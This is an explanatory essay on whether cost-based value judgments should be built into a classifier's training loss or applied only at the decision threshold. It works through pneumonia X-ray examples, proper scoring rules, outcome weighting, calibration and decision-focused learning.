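# Should value judgments shape what an AI believes or only what it does?

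## Two places to put a value judgment

Many AI systems estimate how likely something is so that a person or a machine can act on the estimate. The right action also depends on how much each possible mistake matters, which is a value judgment that data alone cannot settle. Engineers can add this judgment at either of two points. In a belief-first design, they train a model to give accurate probabilities and weigh harms and benefits only when choosing an action. In value-embedded training, they include the harms or benefits in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is designed to reduce. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about which design gives truer beliefs and which gives better decisions.

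### One X-ray, two designs

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with a model that reads chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed pneumonia can kill. Suppose doctors judge a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

In the belief-first design, the model takes an X-ray and outputs a probability q that the patient has pneumonia. This probability is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, based on how strongly the image supports the diagnosis. The hospital then calculates the expected loss of each action by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 99. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 1 − q. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is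 ill, so its expected loss is 99q. Treatment is better when 1 − q is less than 99q, which happens when q is above 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. The probability at which the best action changes, here 0.01, is called the decision threshold.

The value-embedded design applies the 99 earlier, during training. An error on a patient who had pneumonia counts 99 times as much as the same error on a patient who did not. This is outcome weighting, because the weight depends on whether the patient actually had pneumonia. The hospital then treats a patient whenever the model's output is at least 0.5, the usual cutoff for a yes-or-no classifier.

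Counting patients shows why 0.01 becomes 0.5. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients whose X-rays look alike are ill. With the weights, those 10 count as 990, and the 990 healthy patients still count as 990. The two groups count equally, so with the usual losses the best output for such an image is 0.5. If 30 of the 1,000 are ill, they count as 2,970 against 970, and the best output rises to about 0.75. The table shows the calculation for three patients, assuming the model has learned each patient's q correctly.

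| Probability of pneumonia (q) | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Output after 99-to-1 training | Decision in both designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.33 | Do not treat |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.75 | Treat |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 19.80 | 0.96 | Treat |

Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that the two designs lead to the same decision for every patient if the weights have the same ratio as the costs and the underlying q is the same in both. The dispute is over whether q is the same. Engineers use the loss to train the model as well as to grade it, so a model trained with a different loss may learn different things from the same X-rays.

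Weighted losses are common, though the weights do not always express a value judgment. In *CheXNet* (2017), Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, weighting ill patients by the healthy share of the training set and healthy patients by the ill share. If 1% of the images show pneumonia, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. The ratio is again 99 to 1, although nobody has asked how bad a missed case is. Autor and colleagues note that their own ratio could reflect either how harmful a miss is or how rare the disease is. The weights affect the model in the same way whichever reason the engineer had.

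### The threshold in general

For any two-way decision in which only the mistakes cost something, the threshold is

τ = c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)),

and the better action is to treat, or raise the alarm, when q is at least τ. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so it makes no difference whether the hospital counts in dollars or in days of illness. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use a homelier case: carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1, getting caught in the rain without one costs 0.9, and so the umbrella is worth taking once the chance of rain reaches 10%.

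Right decisions can have costs too, since treating a patient who is ill still takes drugs and a bed. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, accounts for this with a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The formula keeps the same form, but instead of the full cost of each mistake, it uses how much more the mistake costs than the right decision would in the same circumstances.

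The costs may also change from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of its size, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. With these numbers, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. It will therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably honest. A bank that has the probabilities can set a new threshold for each payment without changing the model.

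Neither design helps if the costs make no sense. Elkan found an error in the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data. The table put the cost of denying a loan at 1 if the customer would have repaid and 0 if the customer would have defaulted. But a bank that denies a loan has the same money either way, so the two entries must be equal. Whoever made the table counted a missed profit as a cost in one cell and measured the other cells from a different baseline.

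### What makes a probability good

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Gopalan and Hu stress that calibration is useful in practice because a person who has only a calibrated probability to go on can apply the ordinary threshold to it, just as if it were the best probability anyone could give.

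Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a predictor can ignore its input and still be calibrated. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, and Model A gives every patient a probability of 0.02. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has learned nothing from the X-rays. Since 0.02 is above the threshold of 0.01, the hospital treats all 1,000 patients, including the 980 who don't have pneumonia.

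Model B gives 200 of the patients a 0.095 probability of being ill and the other 800 a probability of 0.00125. Of the 200, 19 are ill; of the 800, one is. Model B is also calibrated, but now the hospital treats only the 200. The 181 false alarms and one missed case, which counts as 99, add up to a loss of 280, compared with 980 for Model A. Model B is more informative, meaning that its probabilities better separate cases that differ.

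A model can also be informative but slightly miscalibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is a couple of percentage points off on the toss-up days and almost always right on the rest. Anyone planning a picnic should prefer the second forecaster, although only the first is calibrated. So losing informativeness to preserve calibration would be a bad trade, while the reverse might be worthwhile, especially if someone could correct the miscalibration afterwards.

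An X-ray classifier holds a belief about one thing. A robot or a self-driving car needs a world model, the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term. Some people use it mainly for a compact representation of the present situation, and others for a simulator that predicts how the situation will develop. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only a representation of the present. It defines a network as containing a world model if some simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. Accurate output is not enough, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing a model of the game.

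Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan, which determines what the motors do. Engineers could train the floor plan to be accurate and give the route planner a heavy penalty for hitting a vase, or they could pass the penalty for broken vases back through the whole network, including the floor plan. Passing the error in the final action back through every part of a system is called end-to-end training, even if the system has separate parts. Self-driving companies face the same choice on a much larger scale.

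### Three questions

"Should values shape beliefs?" runs together questions that can have different answers.

Embedding values in a model can change what it reports. In the table above, a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia gets an output of 0.75. A doctor who reads that number as a probability will greatly overestimate the risk, even though the decision to treat is correct.

Another question is whether the weighting changes what the model learns, and so how informative its outputs are. If the weighted model gives 0.33 to the patient whose original probability was 0.005 and 0.75 to the patient whose probability was 0.03, it still distinguishes them, and anyone who knows the weights can recover the original probabilities. If it gives both patients 0.6, no later threshold can separate them.

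The third question is how well the system acts, which for the hospital means the total cost of its false alarms and missed cases. The other two answers don't settle this. A model might report distorted numbers and still act well on them. It might even learn less about patients in general than another model and still cost the hospital less, if what it learned helps it distinguish risks near the threshold where decisions change. A hospital that treats at 1% gains nothing from telling a 40% risk from a 60% risk, because it treats both patients.

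### Where people stand

The case for keeping values out of learning dates back to at least 2001, when Elkan recommended learning a classifier from the training data as given and then computing the best decisions from its probabilities. This has since become ordinary engineering advice. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem and a decision problem, and warns that the default cutoff of 0.5 is wrong for most uses. In its tumour example, the sensible cutoff is much lower because missing a cancer is far worse than doing another test.

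Autor and colleagues argue for the same order of work on economic grounds. A classifier has to learn to tell cases apart and also to choose what to output, and in their view a loss that gives the right incentive for choosing may give the wrong one for learning. They call the opposing view the "aligned learning premise", which holds that training on the human's objective improves performance on that objective because the objective informs what the machine learns. They test this premise on chest X-rays and photographs of everyday objects. Gans adds theorems on when separation is best, but puts more weight on the fact that objectives change. Regulators revise rules, organisations shift their priorities, and users differ, so a model that has learned plain probabilities stays useful when the objective changes. Computer scientists have pursued a similar goal called omniprediction, which Gopalan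 and Hu describe as building a single predictor that does as well as a chosen class of competitors on any loss from a large family. For example, people could use the same rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a garden party or run the sprinklers.

The opposing view is that predictions serve decisions, so the decision should set the standard. In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina (2006) argue that judging a forecast depends on the decision maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints, and they derive a loss function from the decision problem itself. They also argue that squared error, the standard choice, is not neutral because it implies restrictive and rather unrealistic preferences. A forecaster who adopts it has therefore made a value judgment without noticing. This complicates the view that a loss function can simply leave values out. Their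 subject, however, is how to grade forecasts. Gans finds their logic compelling when the forecasting method is fixed, but disagrees with applying it when the loss also trains the model.

Researchers in decision-focused learning train models according to the decisions they lead to. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other varies with a feature x that stands for weather and traffic. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the varying cost well overall, but a driver using it would switch routes at x = 4, when the right place to switch is near x = 1. Another line predicts the cost less accurately but puts the switch in the right place. On this view the second line is the better model, because the driver wanted to know which road to take.

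The remedy is to train on a decision loss, the cost of the action taken on a prediction. In Liu's version, it is the cost of the chosen route minus the cost of the route that would have been best in hindsight. Suppose the fixed route costs 1 and the varying route turns out to cost 1.5. If a model predicted 3 for the varying route, its error is 1.5, but the driver takes the fixed route and loses nothing. A model that predicted 0.9 has a smaller error of 0.6, yet the driver takes the varying route and loses 0.5. The belief-first camp can accept decision loss as a way to evaluate a model. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey by Mandi and colleagues, notes that researchers who train for accuracy on such tasks still judge the finished model by its decisions. The camps disagree about whether to use decision loss in training as well.

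Several of these writers think the answer depends on the circumstances. Liu expects training on the decision loss to help under misspecification, when the model family cannot represent the true pattern however much data it gets, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. When the family can represent the pattern, Liu expects learning from decisions to be slower, because a decision reveals much less than a full prediction. Gans would separate values from learning when objectives may shift, and embed them when users cannot apply the right threshold themselves, as may be true of a busy doctor whose screen reads 0.02. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines both kinds of training by using the decision loss and adding to each update a push towards accurate prediction.

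## What weighting a loss does to the probabilities a model reports

Much of this disagreement concerns models that are too simple or have too little data. Without those limits, we can work out what each kind of weighting does from mathematics alone. Suppose a hospital has unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. The model can then set its output for each kind of X-ray independently. Among patients whose X-rays look alike, a share q have pneumonia, and the model must give all of them the same number p. Training therefore amounts to finding, for each kind of X-ray, the p with the lowest average loss.

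Write L(p, 1) for the loss when a patient with report p turns out to be ill, and L(p, 0) for the loss when the patient turns out to be healthy. The average loss in the group is

q L(p, 1) + (1 − q) L(p, 0).

The best p depends on the loss function, and for some loss functions it differs from q even before anyone adds weights.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when p equals q, whatever the value of q. It is strictly proper if every other p gives a higher average loss. The idea comes from the study of human forecasters, who may report probabilities they don't believe if doing so improves their scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to at least 1952. Researchers developed it in the 1970s for forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules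 for estimation* (2025), and engineers now use the same rules to train models.

The simplest example is squared loss, also known as the Brier score. If a forecaster reports probability p, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. A forecaster who reports 0.3 has an average loss of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0.1 or 0.5 raises the average to 0.25. If the event's true probability is q, the slope of the average loss is 2(p − q), so the average loss is lowest when p equals q.

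Log loss is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The slope of its average is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is also zero only at p = q. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, note that neural networks are often trained on this loss under the name cross-entropy. Log loss differs from squared loss mainly in that it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0.01, the log loss is 4.6 and the squared loss is 0.980. At a probability of 0.001, the log loss rises to 6.9, but the squared loss rises only to 0.998. At a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite.

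Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. With a 30% chance of rain, an honest report has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a report of 0% averages only 0.30. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, find that the square is the only power of the error that is proper.

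### The lowest possible loss

Even the best report leaves some loss, because nobody can know which of the lookalike patients are ill. The average of this unavoidable loss is the Bayes risk, H(q). For squared loss it is q(1 − q), which is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5. For log loss it is the entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Both curves are concave, shaped like an arch.

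The Bayes risk of any loss has this shape. Under squared loss, the average loss from reporting 0.3 rises in a straight line from 0.09 when the probability q is 0 to 0.49 when q is 1. Every possible report has its own line, and the Bayes risk at each q is the height of the lowest line. The lower edge of a set of straight lines can only be straight or bend downwards. The line for a report of 0.3 touches the curve at q = 0.3 and lies above it everywhere else. At q = 0.5, the line is at 0.29 and the curve is at 0.25, so a forecaster who reports 0.3 when the probability is 0.5 loses an extra 0.04 on average.

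The construction also works in reverse, as the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971. For any strictly concave curve, the tangent at p has heights at q = 1 and q = 0 that equal L(p, 1) and L(p, 0) for a strictly proper loss. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version, though they use rewards instead of losses, so their curves bend upwards. There are therefore as many strictly proper losses as such curves, and "train for accuracy" does not specify which loss to use.

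The bend in the curve also gives an informative model a lower loss. Of the two calibrated models in the previous section, Model A gives every patient the same probability, while Model B separates 200 riskier patients from the other 800. Average squared loss is 0.0196 for Model A and 0.0182 for Model B, a reduction of 7%. Average log loss is 0.098 for Model A and 0.070 for Model B, a reduction of 28%. The difference between these reductions matters when a model can't learn everything.

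Silva Filho and colleagues split a proper loss into calibration loss, which comes from assigning the wrong probability to a group of cases, and refinement loss, which comes from putting different cases in the same group. In their ten-case example, a squared loss of 0.71 consists of 0.19 calibration loss and 0.52 refinement loss. Changing the probability assigned to each group could remove only the calibration loss.

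Suppose the hospital wants the loss to reflect its judgment that one kind of error is 99 times as bad as the other. The table shows the best report under each of four approaches for patients whose chance of pneumonia is 3%.

| Training loss | Example | Best report when q = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, strictly proper | Log loss | 0.03 |
| Outcome weighting | Patients who were ill count 99 times | 0.75 |
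| Input weighting | X-rays from intensive care count 10 times | 0.03 |
| Threshold weighting | A proper loss most sensitive near 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Decision loss | 99 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm | Any number above 0.01 |

### Weighting by outcome

Outcome weighting multiplies the loss by w₁ when the patient was ill and by w₀ when the patient was healthy. The average loss in a group becomes

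w₁q L(p, 1) + w₀(1 − q) L(p, 0).

Dividing this by the total weight, w₁q + w₀(1 − q), doesn't change which p is best. The result is the ordinary average loss for a group in which the share of ill patients is

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

A strictly proper loss is lowest when the report equals the share, so this fraction is the best report. Gans derives the formula for log loss. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove it for every differentiable strictly proper loss, so switching from log loss to squared loss would not avoid the distortion.

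The formula is easier to follow in odds, the number of ill patients for each healthy one. Outcome weighting multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀. With weights of 99 to 1, it has these effects:

| True probability (q) | True odds | Odds after weighting | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 891 to 1 | 0.999 |

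The patients stay in the same order, but the spacing between their probabilities changes a great deal. Probabilities below 0.01 spread out over the range from 0 to 0.5, and those from 0.5 to 1 end up between 0.99 and 1.

Real networks can follow the formula closely. Caplin and colleagues trained networks on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which carried a pneumonia label. They used weights of 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, and averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image. With equal weights, the outputs matched the actual rates of pneumonia. As the weights grew more unequal, the outputs moved further from those rates but stayed close to the curve the formula predicts.

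### Recovering the probability

Since outcome weighting multiplies the odds, anyone who knows the weights can divide them again. The inverse formula is

q = w₀p / (w₀p + w₁(1 − p)).

A report of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing those odds by 99 gives 3 to 99, or a probability of about 0.03. When Caplin and colleagues applied this correction to their X-ray outputs, the corrected numbers were calibrated. The correction needed no further data because it used only the weights the researchers had chosen.

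Rounding the output can make it impossible to recover the true probability accurately. If the hospital's software shows two decimal places, a reading of 0.99 could represent any output from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to a true probability between 0.40 and 0.67. A reading of 0.50 is far more precise, since it corresponds to a true probability between 0.0098 and 0.0102. The weighting makes the rounded output precise near the 1% treatment threshold but imprecise at high probabilities. This imprecision doesn't matter while the hospital treats at 1%. But if beds run short and the hospital decides to treat only patients with at least a 50% chance of pneumonia, it can't tell whether a patient with a reading of 0.99 qualifies.

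Random error in the outputs has the same effect. If training leaves an output of 0.990 off by 0.005 in either direction, the corrected probability can fall anywhere in the same range, 0.40 to 0.67. Caplin and colleagues think averaging many networks probably helps explain why their correction worked, since single networks of this type tend to be overconfident.

The inverse also works only if training found the best reports and someone recorded the weights. If the record is missing, the hospital can take recent patients whose diagnoses it knows and count how many of those with each output were ill. Silva Filho and colleagues review methods that learn such a correction from data kept out of training. But if the model gives two kinds of patients the same output, the hospital can learn only their average risk from the counts.

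### Judging forecasters by disasters

People often weight outcomes without meaning to. After a flood, a financial crash or an earthquake, they ask who predicted it. This gives days with disasters a weight of 1 and all other days 0. With w₀ = 0, the formula gives a best report of 1 for every q above zero, so a forecaster scores best by predicting disaster every day.

Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 1,000. A careful forecaster gives a 20% chance of flooding on 50 threatening days, which include all 10 flood days, and 0% on the rest. An alarmist gives a 100% chance every day. On the 10 flood days alone, the alarmist's squared loss is zero and the careful forecaster's is 0.64 a day. Over all 1,000 days, the careful forecaster's losses total 8 and the alarmist's total 990.

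Sebastian Lerch and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public remembers only extreme events, forecasters who exaggerate the risk of them will look better than forecasters who report honestly. Similarly, if developers test predictive models only on recordings of accidents, a model that overstates the risk can score better than a well-calibrated one.

A fairer test would use the 50 threatening days, because anyone could have picked them out in advance from the rainfall upstream. Choosing days this way doesn't favour exaggeration. The careful forecaster's total loss on those days is still 8, against 40 for the alarmist.

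### Weighting by situation

Weighting a loss by input does not change the probabilities a model reports. Suppose a developer wants a self-driving car's pedestrian predictor to be especially good near schools and counts every school-zone scene ten times. In one kind of school-zone scene, a child steps into the road 2% of the time. The weight multiplies the loss by ten whether or not the child steps out, so the average loss for these scenes is ten times as high for every probability the model could report, and it is still lowest at 0.02.

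Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, reaches the same result for training sets that overrepresent some kinds of cases, which has the same effect as giving those cases extra weight. If the selection depends only on the inputs, the share of positive outcomes among cases with the same inputs doesn't change, so a method that models this share directly will still find it, given enough data.

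Zadrozny also tested several methods on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. For logistic regression, which models the share directly, the harm from this imbalance shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence, the error rate rose with more data. The guarantee therefore holds only for suitable methods, and only as the training set becomes very large.

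Weighting can also distort the reported probabilities when the weight depends on something missing from the model's input. Suppose the developer identifies school zones from a map, but the model receives only camera images, and some school streets look exactly like ordinary ones. Pedestrians step out in 5% of the scenes near schools and 1% of the others. If the two kinds of street are equally common, the correct probability for a scene that could be either is 0.03. With a tenfold weight on school zones, the report that minimises the expected loss is (10 × 0.05 + 0.01)/11, or about 0.046. Among scenes that look the same on camera, the map-based weight acts partly as a weight on outcomes, because scenes in which people step out are more likely to be near schools.

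### Weighting by threshold

A developer can also choose a proper loss that is most sensitive near the probabilities at which decisions change. For example, a forecast might go to many people who each have a decision to make. False alarms and misses harm them differently, so their thresholds for acting differ too. For a person with threshold c, we can scale the harms so that a false alarm counts as c and a miss as 1 − c. The total harm across everyone is then a proper loss, because an honest forecast lets each person act exactly when they should, and no other forecast can give a lower expected total.

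The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper loss for a yes-or-no event has this form. Buja and colleagues write it as

L(p, y) = ∫ L_c(p, y) ω(c) dc,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, L_c is the cost to a person with threshold c, and the weight function ω(c) says how many people in the crowd have that threshold. For squared loss, the crowd is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For log loss, ω(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts about 25 times as many people at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.5.

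A wrong forecast hurts only the people in the crowd whose decisions it changes. If the chance of rain is 30% and the forecaster says 50%, those with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 take precautions they should have skipped. If thresholds are spread evenly and losses are scaled to match squared loss, their extra losses add up to 0.04, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.21 in the rain example.

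Threshold weighting changes how many of the imaginary people have each threshold. Buja and colleagues use a family of weight functions that can concentrate around any chosen threshold, which they call "tailoring" the loss. For the hospital, most of the imaginary people would have thresholds close to 0.01. The slope of the average loss is now (p − q) ω(p), which is zero at p = q however large ω becomes near 0.01. As long as some weight remains everywhere, p = q is the only report that minimises the average loss. A model that can fit anything will therefore report the same probabilities whichever weights the developer chooses. The choice matters for a model that has to be wrong somewhere, because it determines where errors are penalised most. Strongly peaked weights can also make the loss harder to minimise, since it may no longer be convex and may then have more than one local minimum.

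Weighting outcomes also implicitly weights decision thresholds. If the outputs of the 99-to-1 log loss are converted back into probabilities, the resulting loss is strictly proper but weights thresholds differently from ordinary log loss. By Gans's formula for the curvature of its Bayes risk, it is 50 times as sensitive as ordinary log loss at q = 0.01, about 9 times at 0.1, and about twice at 0.5. Outcome weighting therefore changes the reported probabilities and also makes training more sensitive to differences between low probabilities. With unlimited data and capacity, only the change in reported probabilities has any effect, so inverting it recovers q exactly.

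### Training on the decision alone

Decision loss covers one decision-maker instead of many. Here it is the hospital, which treats patients when their reported probability of pneumonia is above 0.01. For patients with a 3% chance of pneumonia, treatment has a lower average loss than sending them home. Reports of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9 all lead to treatment, so they share the lowest average loss.

Decision loss is still a proper scoring rule, because no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. But it isn't strictly proper, because any other report on the same side of the threshold does equally well. The outputs of a perfectly trained model therefore show only which side of the threshold each patient's probability is on, and a developer who later wants the probabilities can't recover them from those outputs.

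The Bayes risk is the smaller of 99q and 1 − q. It rises linearly to 0.99 at q = 0.01, then falls linearly to zero at q = 1. Because the falling side is straight, separating patients whose probabilities all lie on it does not lower the Bayes risk. Suppose a group with a 40% chance of illness consists of two equal halves, one at 20% and one at 60%. A model that learns to tell them apart lowers its average squared loss from 0.24 to 0.20, but its decision loss stays at 0.60.

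If the hospital adds together the losses from three decisions with thresholds at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a perfectly trained model must place each patient in one of four probability bands. As more thresholds are added closer together, the sum approaches a strictly proper loss and the bands narrow to exact probabilities. A system trained on a wide range of decisions may therefore need something close to full probabilities, even if nobody rewards it for accuracy itself.

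### Weights and base rates

Counting each ill patient nine times has the same effect on the best report as adding eight copies of that patient to the training set, which makes the disease look more common. Elkan showed that an engineer can make a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 act at a threshold τ instead by multiplying the number of healthy patients by τ/(1 − τ). For a threshold of 0.01, that means keeping one healthy patient in 99 or giving each healthy patient 1/99 of the usual weight.

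Elkan also shows how a probability should change when the same case comes from a different population. Suppose 1% of patients at a general clinic have pneumonia, and a patient there with a certain X-ray has a 3% chance of having it. In a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, the odds of illness are 99 times as high before anyone looks at an X-ray. If ill patients' X-rays look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients', a ward patient with the same X-ray has about a 75% chance of pneumonia. Weighting the loss 99 to 1 produces the same number, so the weighted model's output is an accurate probability for a hospital where pneumonia is much more common.

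As a result, readers need to know how a model was trained to interpret its output. An output of 0.5 may describe a patient with a 10% chance of illness if the weights were 9 to 1, or a patient with a 50% chance if there were no weights. An unweighted model could also output 0.5 for the patient with a 10% chance if its training set had nine times the clinic's odds of illness. Caplin and colleagues caution that copying cases and weighting them can still affect training differently, so one method may produce a well-calibrated model when the other doesn't.

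### Reading beliefs from choices

Decision theorists have found the same ambiguity in people's choices. Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1,000 if the river floods and one that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. An observer can't tell from this whether the homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 50% and values money equally in both cases, or puts it at 10% and values money nine times as much after a flood, when there is a house to repair. The second explanation fits as well as the first because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1.

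In economics, a person has state-dependent utility when the value they place on a prize depends on which event occurs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show that such a person's choices need not determine their probabilities. The usual methods for inferring beliefs from bets assume that some prizes are worth the same whatever happens. If that assumption fails, one can multiply an event's probability by some factor, divide the value of every outcome in that event by the same factor, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and predict the same choices.

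An auditor who sees only which patients a hospital treats can't separate a system's estimates of illness from the weight it gives each kind of mistake. For the same patient, one system might estimate a 3% chance of illness and count a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while another might estimate 75% and count the two mistakes equally. If their estimates for all other patients differ by the same factor in the odds, the systems will treat exactly the same people, so more records of treatment decisions won't help the auditor tell them apart.

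The auditor could use other evidence, such as the weights in the training code or a follow-up of the patients with an output of 0.75, which would show that only about 3 in 100 were ill. Follow-up works for pneumonia because the hospital sees many patients and eventually learns who was ill. It is much less useful for rare events, and useless for a forecast about something that can happen only once.

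Even with plenty of cases, counting outcomes checks a group's average risk, not each patient's. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove that when the same input hardly ever appears twice, no test on a limited sample can reliably distinguish a model that gives the true probabilities from one that is far off. They illustrate the gap with artificial documents, whose true probability of belonging to a topic they could calculate. Their classifier was almost perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities for individual documents were far from the true ones.

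## How weighted losses change what a model learns

With unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern, outcome weighting changes only the model's output numbers, and anyone who knows the weights can undo the change. Real networks learn from limited data, and engineers stop training before the networks have learned every pattern. Which patterns a network learns depends partly on how much each one lowers the loss. A weighted loss may therefore keep a network from learning distinctions it would have learned without the weights, and no later correction can restore them.

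### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues say that the loss gives a classifier "incentives" for two tasks, learning to tell patients apart and choosing what to output. The word is figurative. Training adjusts the network in small steps that lower the loss, so the more a pattern lowers the loss, the more it shapes the network. Autor and colleagues model the two tasks as separate steps, though the network need not carry them out that way.

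Human doctors differ in the same two ways. Autor's *Roy Models Part 2* (2026) describes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 radiologists who treated American veterans. Hospitals assigned patients to whoever was on call, so the radiologists saw similar patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, accepting more false alarms in exchange. They must therefore also have differed in skill, which can reduce both kinds of error.

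The learning identity separates the two tasks in a classifier's loss. Sort the patients by the model's output P, and let Q be the share of patients with that output who are ill. With Y equal to 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one,

E[L(P, Y)] = E[Q L(P, 1) + (1 − Q) L(P, 0)].

The left side is the average loss over all patients, and the right side is the same average calculated group by group. Q describes what the model has learned, and P is what it outputs.

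Model B from the earlier example separates 200 riskier patients from 800 others. If 99-to-1 training leaves those groups intact, the model outputs 0.91 for the first group and 0.11 for the second. The hospital can still count 19 ill patients among the 200 and one among the 800, so Q is 0.095 and 0.00125, the same as without the weights, and only the model's output for each group has changed. If the weights had led the model to merge the groups, Q would be 0.02 for everyone, and the hospital could no longer use the model to tell which patients were riskier.

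### The reward for a finer distinction

Once a model reports the best number for each group, the remaining loss is the Bayes risk H(Q), averaged over the groups. The model can lower it further only by splitting groups into higher-risk and lower-risk patients. Such a split lowers the average because H is concave (it curves downward), and the reduction is larger where H curves more sharply.

Autor and colleagues measure the marginal value of learning by the slope of H. For weighted log loss, the slope is

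H′(q) = −w₁ log p + w₀ log(1 − p),

where p is the best output for a group whose true probability is q. Raising w₁ has two opposing effects. It multiplies the first term, but it also pushes p towards 1, where log p is close to zero. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output is 0.96 at q = 0.2 and 0.99 at q = 0.5, so learning which of these probabilities is right hardly changes the output or the loss. If only ill patients count, the best output is always 1, as it was for the alarmist who predicted a flood every day, and learning has no value at all.

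The height of the slope can mislead, however. Gans points out that adding a straight line to H changes nothing about learning, because splitting a group leaves its average probability the same. What matters is how fast the slope changes, which is the curvature of H. Write D for w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)q. The best output is p = w₁q/D, and it rises with q at the rate w₀w₁/D². Differentiating the slope then gives

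H″(q) = −w₀w₁ / (q(1 − q)D).

Suppose the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which sum to one. The matching unweighted loss has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and its curvature is −0.5/(q(1 − q)). Dividing the first curvature by the second gives the reward for a small distinction relative to unweighted log loss:

0.0198 / (0.01 + 0.98q).

The second column of the table shows this ratio. The other two show the same loss on different scales.

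| True probability (q) | Weights 0.99 and 0.01, against 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 99 and 1, against 1 and 1 | Scaled to the same starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 9.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.025 |

When the weights sum to one, the ratio of the weighted to the unweighted loss reduction equals 1 at the decision threshold. Weighting therefore strengthens learning below the threshold and weakens it above. Suppose a group has an average illness risk of 0.2%, with half its members at 0.1% and half at 0.3%. Telling the halves apart reduces the weighted loss 1.7 times as much as the unweighted loss. If the average risk is instead 40%, with halves at 20% and 60%, the weighted reduction is a nineteenth of the unweighted one.

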